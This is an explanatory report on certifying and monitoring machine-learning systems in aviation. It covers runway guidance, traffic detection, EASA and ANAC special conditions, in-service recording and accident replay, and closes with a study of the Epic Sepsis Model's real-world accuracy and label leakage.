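Suppose the filter predicts a corner at pixel 100 with a typical error of 2 pixels, and the network puts it at 106 with a typical error of 4. Then K is 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.2, and the filter's estimate is 101.2. If the network wrongly reports a typical error of 1 pixel, K rises to 0.8 and the estimate moves to 104.8. An overconfident network can therefore make the filter rely too much on wrong answers, which is one reason the second project examined how to estimate a network's uncertainty and check the estimate. A filter can also discard any answer that is too far from its prediction, such as a corner that jumps 200 pixels between images.

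To see how much filtering can help, take a simplified filter that looks at ten images and goes wrong only if the network is wrong on at least six of them. If the network is wrong on 1% of images and the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong result is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of ten. This comes to about one in five billion. An error rate that no regulator would accept has apparently turned into one that would satisfy the strictest rule in aviation.

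But the errors are not independent, because successive images show the same runway in the same light through the same lens. Whatever caused an error in one image is probably still there in the next. Suppose low sun makes the network fail on all ten images in one of every thousand ten-image stretches, and in the other stretches it fails at random on 0.9% of images. The network still fails on about 1% of images overall, so a test that counted only failed images could not distinguish it from a network with independent errors. However, the filter now goes wrong in one stretch out of a thousand, about five million times as often as it would if the errors were independent.

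Filtering removes brief, random errors but does little about persistent ones, some of which even match the filter's predictions. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, for example, the taxiway's corners will move across the image much as the runway's would.

The same dependence reduces the value of the test data. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two images from the same approach, then n images are worth roughly

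n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. An approach that lasts three minutes at one image a second gives 180 images. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about two. A thousand recorded approaches would supply 180,000 images but only about 2,000 independent ones, so a developer who entered 180,000 into the formula for a test margin would get a figure that was much too small.

It is safer to count approaches. If the whole system completes a thousand independent approaches without a failure, the rule of three (the 3/n limit from the earlier sections) gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of approaches. This is a far weaker claim than one in five billion, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about successive images. The approaches do have to be independent, and a thousand landings at one airport in the same month are unlikely to be.

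### Inputs the network was not built for

These figures apply only while the images in service resemble those in the tests. Cima and colleagues describe checking this as a prerequisite for any guarantee about performance on new data. During flight, an out-of-distribution detector checks the images and withholds the guidance when one looks too different from those in the tests.

Suppose a share q of the images in service is unfamiliar and the detector misses a share m of those. If the network's error rate on familiar images is E, the share of all images on which it gives an undetected wrong answer is at most

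(1 − q)E + qm,

even if the network is wrong on every unfamiliar image. With 1% of images unfamiliar and a detector that misses a tenth of them, the unfamiliar images add at most a tenth of a percentage point. The developers can lower m by making the detector more sensitive, but it will then reject more good images too, and pilots may stop relying on guidance that keeps disappearing.

Both q and m are hard to measure. To estimate m, the developers need a collection of unfamiliar images, but they can only collect the kinds they have thought of. A detector that catches 99% of images with snow or a cracked lens may still accept images with glare from a wet runway. The value of q depends on where operators fly the aircraft, which the developers can only forecast. The detector therefore reduces the risk by an amount that is hard to estimate reliably.

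### Spotting other aircraft

For the second project, EASA and Daedalean chose a system that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. They cited its safety benefit, its complexity and its potential to enable more autonomous flight. By then, Daedalean had partnered with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring products based on machine learning to market.

Traffic detection is harder than landing guidance. A runway has a fixed, charted position, so satellite navigation offers an independent check, but another aircraft can be almost anywhere. If it has no working transponder (the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and height), the camera may be the only onboard equipment that can detect it. The pilot also can't tell from an empty display whether the sky is clear or the network has missed an aircraft.

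Distance matters even more here than it does for the runway. With a finer camera, whose pixels each cover a fiftieth of a degree, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is about ten pixels wide at three kilometres and five at six. Two such aircraft flying head-on at 60 metres a second each would close a three-kilometre gap in 25 seconds. If the pilot needs 12 seconds to look, decide and turn, the system has 13 seconds to find the other aircraft and raise the alert. A detection rate averaged over all images is a poor guide to whether the alert will come in time, because the network could score well by detecting aircraft already too close to avoid.

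The dependence between images is stronger when two aircraft are on a collision course. If they fly straight towards the same point at steady speeds, each stays at a constant angle from the other. In the camera image, the other aircraft grows but hardly moves, and the hills or cloud behind it barely change. If the network fails to detect it against that background, it may well keep failing until the aircraft is much larger. An aircraft that poses no threat drifts across the image, which gives the network chances to detect it against different backgrounds. Test results mostly from harmless traffic could therefore overstate how well the system would perform in a near-collision.

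The network must also avoid false alarms. At one image a second, a network that wrongly reports an aircraft in one of every thousand empty images raises between three and four false alarms an hour. A tracker can remove many of these by requiring several detections in a row, but each extra image shortens the warning by a second. Dirt on the lens may still pass this test because it stays in the same place in the image, as an aircraft on a collision course does.

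Cima and colleagues also consider how to divide the assurance levels between the network and the other components. Engineers can sometimes accept a lower level for one component if an independent component would catch its failures. A filter is not independent in this sense, because it works only on the network's output and cannot recover an aircraft that the network never reported.

The joint study of the traffic detector finished in May 2021, but approval has taken much longer than the analysis. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA's first AI applications to be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection, all within twelve months. It is unclear whether EASA or the FAA has approved the detector since. The joint study also anticipated adding the detector to EASA's guidance as a worked example, but Issue 02 does not list it among its aircraft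 cases.

### EASA's special condition

When an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules do not properly cover, a regulator can write a special condition, which sets extra requirements for approval. EASA issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, on 19 April 2022, after applicants in recent projects had proposed to include deep neural networks. It applies to small aeroplanes and is three pages long, most of which is background.

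The condition requires the applicant to comply with each applicable objective in the main chapter of EASA's 2021 concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, and to plan the development accordingly. It adds no separate demands on data, verification or monitoring. For a project under the condition, objectives that EASA had published as provisional guidance became requirements. The number that apply depends on the type of AI and how critical its function is.

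EASA said the condition was needed because the existing rules did not adequately cover explainability (how far people can understand the system's output) or the ethical assessment. It did not list learning assurance among the gaps, presumably because the general rules already required applicants to show that their equipment was safe, and learning assurance was a new way to do that.

The agency also skipped a public consultation on the condition because it had already consulted on the concept paper for ten weeks. This saved time, but people had commented on the paper as guidance, and some might have answered differently if they had known it would become a condition of approval within a year. EASA has since said that it is applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

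### Embraer's runway overrun warning

On 11 December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, approved a special condition for machine learning in a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS). The system alerts pilots in real time if the aircraft may be unable to stop in the distance available. It only gives warnings and cannot brake or steer. ANAC classes it as Level 1 AI, a term EASA also uses for systems that assist a person.

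The underlying calculation is simple in outline. An aircraft that touches down at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a stopping distance of

d = v² / (2a).

An aircraft that lands at 70 metres a second and slows by 2 metres a second every second stops in 1,225 metres. If it lands 5 metres a second faster, it needs about 1,406 metres. If it lands at the original speed but a wet surface means it slows by only 1.5 metres a second every second, it needs about 1,633 metres. The system also has to predict where the aircraft will touch down, and a real calculation must allow for weight, wind, slope, brakes and engine thrust.

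For this task Embraer used multi-layer perceptrons, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of neural network. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. ANAC describes the networks as "frozen", meaning that their weights do not change in service. It says Embraer chose them because they are fast and accurate and use little memory and processing power.

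A neural network can take up much less memory than a lookup table. A network with ten inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output contains 3,151 numbers, while a table that stored an answer for every combination of ten values of each input would have ten billion entries. ANAC's explanation suggests that Embraer's networks replace a calculation that would be too slow or too large for the aircraft's computer, although ANAC does not describe how Embraer trained them.

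If that is right, the evidence is much easier to produce than Daedalean's, because the developers can run the full calculation on the ground for any combination of inputs and use the result as the correct answer. They don't need aircraft to collect photographs or people to label them. A computer might get through three million randomly chosen test cases in a night, while collecting that many by camera would take years of landings.

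They can also say something about inputs that fall between the tests. Suppose they compare the network with the full calculation at every half metre a second of landing speed, and can prove that the difference between the two changes by no more than 20 metres for each metre a second. Any speed lies within a quarter of a metre a second of a tested one, so the error there can exceed the largest error at a tested speed by at most

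20 × 0.25 = 5 metres.

The engineers can add that to the safety margin. With ten inputs, such a grid would need far too many points, so the engineers would have to use the formal methods that the MLEAP project found workable for some small networks. No comparable method exists for photographs, because nobody has a formula that gives the correct runway corners for every possible image.

However, a network that copies a calculation perfectly also copies its errors. If the original calculation assumes the braking of a wet runway and the surface is icy, the network will make the same mistake. Learning assurance covers only how well the network copies the calculation, so conventional evidence about aircraft performance is still needed to show that the calculation is sound.

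Service data can test both parts, since every landing produces an actual stopping distance to compare with the prediction. However, pilots on long runways rarely brake as hard as they could, so an aircraft that used 2,000 metres might have been able to stop in 1,300. Landings on short or slippery runways test the prediction better, but there are fewer of them.

### Which aircraft carry the learned version

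The announcement by ANAC, the Brazilian regulator, refers only to "an Embraer aircraft", but Resolution 784 applies to installing the system on the EMB-550 and the ERJ 190-300 and -400 (ANAC, 2025). The EMB-550 is the business jet sold as the Legacy 500 and the Praetor 600, and the ERJ 190-300 and -400 are the E190-E2 and E195-E2 airliners. ANAC therefore expected all of these aircraft to use machine learning in their overrun warning.

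Neither the announcement nor the agency's summary of the resolution specifies the condition's requirements for data, verification or in-service monitoring. ANAC's use of EASA's Level 1 category suggests that the Brazilian agency drew on the European guidance, but it could have adopted the category without the objectives.

In July 2026, EASA approved a runway overrun system for Embraer's E2 family. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes the system as energy-based, which presumably means it works from the energy the aircraft must lose before it stops. Donald's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* refers to predictive algorithms that Embraer developed, but neither article mentions machine learning.

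The description does not show whether the system uses a neural network, because both a network and ordinary code can calculate part of an energy balance. *ROAAS*, Embraer's brochure for a version that works with Garmin's G3000 avionics, uses the same term and does not mention a network either. EASA may have approved the learned version that the Brazilian condition covers, or one that does the calculation conventionally. If it approved the learned version, it could not have reused its 2022 condition unchanged, because that condition builds on the rules for small aeroplanes and the E2 is a large one. The July approval is therefore not good evidence that EASA has certified a learned component in an airliner.

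### The cost in time and test data

Daedalean and EASA began work on landing guidance in 2019. More than seven years later, the clearest case of an approved learned component is a small network that gives warnings and cannot control the aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a study of how a certification process for AI-based systems might work, says that aviation still has none. This is consistent with ANAC's approval, because a special condition sets requirements for one applicant and does not establish a process for later ones.

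Much of the difference between the companies comes from the cost of an independent test. To show that landing guidance fails on fewer than one approach in a thousand, Daedalean would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure. At six approaches an hour, that is 500 hours of flying, spread over enough airports, seasons and kinds of weather to cover the operational design domain. Embraer's network copies a calculation, so Embraer could run 3,000 tests of it at almost no cost.

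Developers who retrain the network after studying its failures may need a new test set. Cima and colleagues allow developers to compare several models on the same test set, provided they control the comparison carefully. For example, if they choose among 20 models fixed in advance, the margin on 100,000 independent test images rises only from about 0.0059 to 0.0070. That calculation no longer holds if they keep adjusting the models after looking at the results.

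Outsiders can check only part of this work. EASA and Daedalean published 104 of the 135 pages in the full report on the landing project, and Daedalean kept the intellectual property rights. Companies have good reasons to protect their designs. But a second developer of landing guidance that learns the method from the published pages still has to collect its own images, fly its own approaches and agree its own conditions with the regulator.

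## What Europe's aviation guidance asks to be monitored and recorded

Aircraft in service fly the independent approaches that developers can hardly afford to fly as tests, in weather and at airports that nobody chose for testing. These flights provide evidence only if the aircraft records enough about them. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 sets objectives for what a learned system should monitor while it runs, what it should record, and how people should be able to retrieve the recordings.

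### Three uses for the recordings

The operator, usually an airline, uses the recordings to manage the safety of its flights, and the designer uses them for the continuous safety assessment. Official investigators use them to work out what led to an accident or serious incident. EASA allows one recorder to serve several uses, and often prefers a dedicated recorder outside the AI system.

| | Operator's safety management | Designer's continuous safety assessment | Official investigation |
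|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the data | The operator, or someone acting for it | The applicant, or someone acting for it | The safety investigation authority |
| What the data must show | Whether operations are safe and countermeasures work | Departures from expected behaviour, including drift | The sequence of inputs, outputs and crew interactions before the event |
| Period | Long enough to show trends | Long enough to show trends | Long enough to reconstruct the event |
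| Crash-protected memory | No | No | Yes, if the system is airborne |

The objectives do not specify how many hours of data to record for any of these uses. The 25 hours on a flight data recorder are an obvious precedent for investigations, but the trend data might reveal that a camera lens had been clouding over for two months, which 25 hours of recording would not.

Operators already have an established monitoring method, flight data monitoring (FDM). EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) describes how the aircraft records values such as speed and height throughout every flight, the airline routinely collects them, and software searches them for abnormal values or departures from procedure. The airline uses the results to find hazards and see whether its countermeasures work, not to punish crews. With the runway model on board, the airline could count how often pilots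 switch off the guidance and check whether they do so more at some airports than others.

Collecting data is of little use if the software has no indicator for the problem. After a serious incident involving an Airbus A340 at Bogotá in 2017, French investigators recommended that European operators' flight data monitoring (FDM) programmes include indicators of take-off performance, at least for long take-offs. EASA also found that its guidance set no minimum performance for the main steps of FDM and no minimum set of risks to monitor. Its 2025 decision adds both, and sets conditions for how quickly an airline should notice that an aircraft has stopped delivering data and how long it should keep the data. The changes apply two years after the decision's publication.

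Flight data monitoring (FDM) is compulsory in the EU only for commercial aeroplanes above 27,000 kg and some offshore helicopters. Embraer's E2 airliners are well above that limit, but its Praetor 600 business jet and the small aeroplanes covered by EASA's special condition for machine learning are below it. Some of the first aircraft to carry learned components may therefore have no FDM programme to build on.

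### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

Under objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08, the applicant should design the system to check whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), whether its outputs are within set performance limits, and whether its confidence in those outputs is high enough. The aircraft records the results of all three checks.

EASA wants the input check to cover both the range and the distribution of each parameter. The system can check the range during a single flight, for example by noticing that the aircraft is seven kilometres from the runway when the ODD stops at five. A change in distribution shows up only over many flights. In the earlier dusk example, the model failed on 40% of dusk images and about 1% of the others, which averaged 3%. If an airline changes its timetable and dusk rises from 5% to 15% of the images, the average error becomes

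0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 1.05% ≈ 6.9%.

The error rate has more than doubled, although every image is within the ODD and the model has not changed.

Developers also have to choose the level at which to set limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, distinguishes monitors that check system-level conditions, such as the vehicle's state and surroundings, from those that check the ranges and distributions of the data reaching the model. The two types of monitor can give different results. The time of day, the aircraft's position and the reported weather may all be within limits while glare washes out the camera image, or the image may look ordinary while the aircraft is outside its approved conditions.

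One way to bring the boundaries closer is to derive the ODD from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) does this with kernels, which are functions that score how similar two data points are. A common one is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 for identical points and about 0.01 for points 3σ apart. A monitor can compare current conditions with the stored points and warn the crew when the aircraft is getting close to the edge of the domain. The paper presents the result as a monitoring tool that could also feed EASA's continuous safety assessment. It would still miss standing water on the runway if none of the recorded parameters reflected it.

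Outputs are harder to check in flight, where the system can reject little beyond impossible shapes and sudden jumps. After landing, engineers can use the runway's known location and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to calculate where the runway's corners should have appeared in each earlier image. Normal flights can therefore supply labelled test data. This does not work for Daedalean's traffic detector when the other aircraft has no transponder, because nobody may ever know that aircraft was there.

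EASA allows confidence to be based on either actual measurements or an estimate of the uncertainty, which it divides into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few training images of snow, and developers can reduce it by adding suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and developers cannot remove it entirely. A confidence figure that reflects only sensor noise could stay high on a kind of image the network has never seen.

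Engineers can test the network's stated confidence against the landing data. Of 10,000 outputs stated at 99% confidence, about 100 should be wrong. If 400 are wrong, the network is overconfident, and any monitor that relies on its confidence will miss too many errors.

### Choosing metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods

Two further objectives apply before the system enters service. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data it needs for the continuous safety assessment and protects their integrity. Under SA-03, the applicant sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The data should also let engineers look for the root cause of a problem and correct it. One method EASA anticipates is repeating the original safety analysis with in-service figures to check whether the aircraft still meets its safety objectives.

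The threshold and the evaluation period depend on the size of the fleet. If the runway guidance cuts out without explanation on one approach in 500, and the fleet makes 6,000 approaches a month, the designer should expect about 12 such cases a month. If the cases are independent, a threshold of 23 would produce a false alarm in about three months out of a thousand. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach the threshold in about 60% of months, so the designer would probably notice within two months. An airline with 600 approaches a month would expect only one or two cases and would need most of a year to collect the same evidence, so the designer has good reason to combine data from several airlines.

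For aircraft, EASA suggests implementing SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. These are proposals for recurring checks that find hidden faults before a second failure makes them dangerous. A slow loss of performance resembles a hidden fault, since the system goes on producing plausible outputs. If such a loss occurs on average once every λ⁻¹ flight hours and engineers check every T hours, an aircraft spends roughly

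λT / 2

of its time with the fault, provided T is short compared with λ⁻¹. With one loss every 10,000 hours and a check every 500, that is 2.5% of flying time. Checking every 100 hours reduces it to 0.5%. The calculation assumes that each check finds the fault, which is more plausible for a dirty lens than for a subtle error on wet runways.

Unlike many of the data and training objectives, the monitoring and recording objectives apply again whenever a company reuses the component elsewhere, even if it only moves the model to a new onboard computer.

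### What the recorder has to capture

Objective EXP-09 requires the applicant to provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the crew. Recording should start automatically by the time the system starts and continue for as long as it operates.

For monitoring, EASA asks for enough data to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation. Engineers should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. They also need timely access to the data, and software that makes it readable and processes part of it automatically.

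For investigations, the recordings must also show when communication or cooperation between the crew and the system broke down. This may mean recording voices or images of what people do at their workstations. The memory in an aircraft must survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power. The applicant must provide ways to locate the memory and read it if it is damaged.

Pilots have reason to worry about who else will use such recordings. EASA's 2025 changes to FDM strengthen the protection of crew identity, including when an airline uses the data for purposes other than FDM. The European Cockpit Association wants further limits. It told Halldale that operators may only use pilots' data with the pilots' specific collective consent, that manufacturers must not aggregate it for commercial purposes, and that its use should be limited to the system as originally certified.

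That could conflict with the designer's safety work. A company that finds its model makes errors on wet runways would naturally add the recorded images to its training data and sell the improved model. The association would presumably accept using those images to diagnose the fault, but it might object to the new product or ask for a share of its value. Camera images of a runway reveal much less about a pilot than voices or control inputs do, so separate rules for each kind of data might settle part of the dispute.

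### Replaying a bad approach

In the earlier example, the runway model placed the runway forty metres too far left and the pilot broke off the landing. To replay that approach, investigators first need the exact model. The recorder can store a hash, a short code computed from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The developer then supplies the archived file that matches the hash and the version of the software that ran it.

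Next, investigators repeat the pre-processing on the recorded camera images, cropping and shrinking each one and adjusting its brightness. They run the network on the processed images and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. If the outputs match, the network misplaces the runway whenever it receives those images. If the replay gives the correct corners, the problem was somewhere else, perhaps in a faulty memory chip or a crop setting that the replay did not copy. Investigators need the recorded outputs to tell these cases apart.

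The tracking filter complicates the replay because its output depends on earlier images. To start the replay halfway through the approach, investigators need the filter's internal state at that moment. Without it, they have to start from the first image.

The recorded confidence and monitor flags show whether the system detected anything unusual. Investigators also need to know what appeared on the pilot's display, since the software may have smoothed or withheld the network's output. The cockpit voice recording and the control movements show how the crew responded. If the pilot began to turn before the runway symbol moved, the symbol's movement did not cause the turn.

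All of these recordings need a common clock. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers 35 metres in half a second, and a camera that takes six images a second produces three in that time. An error of half a second could therefore match the pilot's reaction to the wrong image.

EASA's means of compliance for investigations cover inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew, but do not mention the model version, the pre-processing settings or the state of a filter. A recording could therefore satisfy them and still not contain enough information for a replay. The developer already has to keep the model under version control, but investigators depend on the developer to hand it over and probably to help them run it.

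### Finding room for the video

For a camera-based system, the most literal reading of "inputs" is the images themselves. A camera with 12 million pixels, one byte for each pixel and six images a second produces

12,000,000 × 6 × 3,600 ≈ 259 GB an hour.

A conventional flight data stream of 1,024 twelve-bit words a second takes up about 138 MB in 25 hours. The raw video would take up about 6.5 TB in the same time, and one second of it needs as much memory as 13 hours of flight data. An airline could probably carry that much ordinary memory, but fitting it into a crash-protected housing or transferring the data after every flight would be much harder.

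The alternatives take up far less room. The sizes below, apart from the raw video, are for a hypothetical design.

| What the aircraft stores | Data per hour | What investigators may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 259 GB | Nothing about the camera's view |
| Images as the network receives them, 512 × 512 pixels | 5.7 GB | The chance to check cropping and shrinking |
| Full images compressed to a hundredth of their size | 2.6 GB | Fine detail that may have caused the error |
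| Features: 4,096 two-byte numbers per image | 177 MB | The picture itself |
| Outputs, confidence and flags: 50 bytes per image | 1.1 MB | Any replay of the network |

Compression at this level discards details that people rarely notice but that a network might respond to. The network could misplace the runway on the original image and find it correctly on the compressed copy, so the replay would not show the error. Developers can estimate this risk in advance by running the network on both versions of their test images and counting how often the answers differ.

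Storing the smaller images that the network receives lets investigators replay its processing exactly. But if the pre-processing cropped out half the runway, they would see only the remaining half and might not learn why the rest was missing.

Features are the numbers that a layer inside the network calculates from the image. With these, investigators can rerun the later layers but not the earlier ones. They cannot see glare on a wet runway by looking at the features. They also generally cannot check that retraining has fixed the fault by feeding the same features to the retrained model, because its layers will have learned different ones.

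Another option is to keep full images for a short time in a rolling buffer, which overwrites its oldest contents. Three minutes of raw video need only 13 GB. If nobody stops the buffer after an incident, it overwrites the evidence. This happened to the cockpit voice recording of the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in January 2024, because the recorder kept only two hours and nobody stopped it in time.

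An event trigger can save the buffer automatically, for instance when a monitor rejects an image. But the system may then save only the failures it has already detected. If the monitor misses a tenth of the model's failures, those will be absent from the saved data, and the monitor will appear to catch every failure.

Saving some approaches at random would remove this bias, but it would capture missed failures slowly. If the aircraft saved one approach in 50, it would capture a missed failure about once in 500,000 approaches. Triggers that do not depend on the model, such as an aborted landing, a disagreement with satellite navigation or a button for the crew, would probably capture more. EASA's objective calls for recording throughout operation, so a trigger that switches the recorder on only after something goes wrong would fall short of it. A buffer that runs continuously and saves the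 preceding minutes when triggered fits the objective better.

A sensible design might combine several of these methods. Crash-protected memory could hold three minutes of the smaller images, which take up less than 300 MB, and 25 hours of outputs, confidence and flags, which take up 27 MB. Ordinary memory could hold the full images, which investigators would recover after most incidents but perhaps not after a fire.

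### What explanation methods add

Even a perfect replay may not show why the network made the mistake. Investigators would know that the network consistently misplaces the runway in certain images, but not whether glare caused the error or the network mistook the edge of a taxiway for the runway. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. It therefore asks applicants to identify who needs explanations, including safety investigators, and to document methods that meet those needs.

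Some methods explain a single output. A saliency map highlights the pixels to which the output was most sensitive, often by calculating

sᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

for each pixel xᵢ, where f is one of the predicted coordinates. If the bright pixels on the map lie along a streak of glare, investigators have a lead. But the map shows only where a small change would have affected the output, and the network might be sensitive to the glare without being misled by it. Investigators can also scramble the network's weights and draw the map again. If it hardly changes, it was not showing much about what the network had learned.

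Local approximation fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. Investigators cover different patches of the image with grey, run the network each time, and estimate how much each patch contributed to the error. If covering the glare reduces the error from 40 metres to 3, while covering the taxiway reduces it only to 39, glare looks like the cause. But a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the test would be worth repeating with a photograph of the same runway without glare.

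Other methods describe the network as a whole. Engineers can search for the images that most strongly activate a unit, and might find that it responds to any long, bright edge. This would help explain why the network responds similarly to glare and runway edges, though it would not prove that the unit caused this error.

The development records can also help investigators find the cause of the error. If they show that only 12 of 40,000 training images have low sun on a wet runway, the developers can add several hundred more, retrain the model and run it on the recorded approach. If this removes the error but adding the same number of ordinary images does not, the shortage of low-sun, wet-runway images was probably the cause, and investigators could make a specific recommendation.

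### The 2025 and 2026 proposals

NPA 2025-07, still a proposal, would give monitoring and record-keeping more legal weight. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and maintain traceable records for oversight, investigations and safety improvement. These duties closely resemble those in Issue 02. In-service monitoring would also show developers when to retrain a model offline.

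EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describes no specific changes to the recording objectives. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes continuous risk assessment after entry into service and "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data. If the system's outputs had no effect on the flight, developers could collect evidence with little added risk. Fifty aircraft each making four approaches a day would complete 3,000 approaches in 15 days, although many would not count as independent.

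According to the blog post, one option for Level 3 systems is to replace human monitoring with an independent oversight system. Investigators could not ask that system what it had detected or why it had not intervened, so they would presumably also need recordings of its inputs and decisions.

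## A hospital sepsis model: detecting lost performance in use

Few aircraft carry learned components, so most of aviation's monitoring of them has yet to begin. Hospitals, however, have used learned models on patients for years. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

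### The developer's figure and Michigan's

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as a pulse rate or a laboratory result, by a weight, adds the products and converts the total into a risk. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. At Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more raised an alert.

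Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at Michigan published an independent test of the model. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, using a definition of sepsis similar to the official US definitions. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

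The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors had often recognised the sepsis already. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

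Much of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 11:40, orders blood tests, then orders antibiotics at noon. If noon counts as the onset, a score that rises at 11:50 because of the blood tests counts as a successful prediction. Singh told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

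The model may have performed this way at Michigan from the first day, so the low figure is not evidence of drift. A hospital that monitored only for changes could have seen a steady 0.63 and found no cause for concern. A hospital needs to measure the model's performance on its own patients before it can tell whether that performance has fallen.

### The alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, before Singh's team published, the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

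Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%.

Some of that increase would have happened even with a perfect model, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. If none of the absent patients would have had an alert, the drop in patient numbers alone would have raised the share to 14% (the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients or from the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis.

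*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) blames drift, a form of what it calls dataset shift, arguing that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, since a fever in April 2020 was much more likely than before to come from a virus, but the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which the model separated septic patients from others about equally well whether or not patients had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts.

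The hospital's decision still seems reasonable, because a system can become unusable even if its model is no worse at ranking patients. Staff had more alerts to answer during an emergency, and hospitals had designed their responses to those alerts for bacterial sepsis.

### Scores that followed the doctors

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan to test whether the model could warn doctors of sepsis they did not already suspect. They calculated its performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

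| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood of many patients with sepsis. In 85% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When scores from after the first such order were excluded, the model did no better than guessing.

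The likely cause is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treating the infection. Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when less information is available. The researchers built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so the harder task might account for a little over half of Epic's drop.

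In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive results. In one before-and-after study, the odds of a sepsis-related death in hospital were 44% lower once the alert was in use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study prone to bias. It identified patients from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved.

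### A second version, trained locally

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems while the first version ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors' first relevant order.

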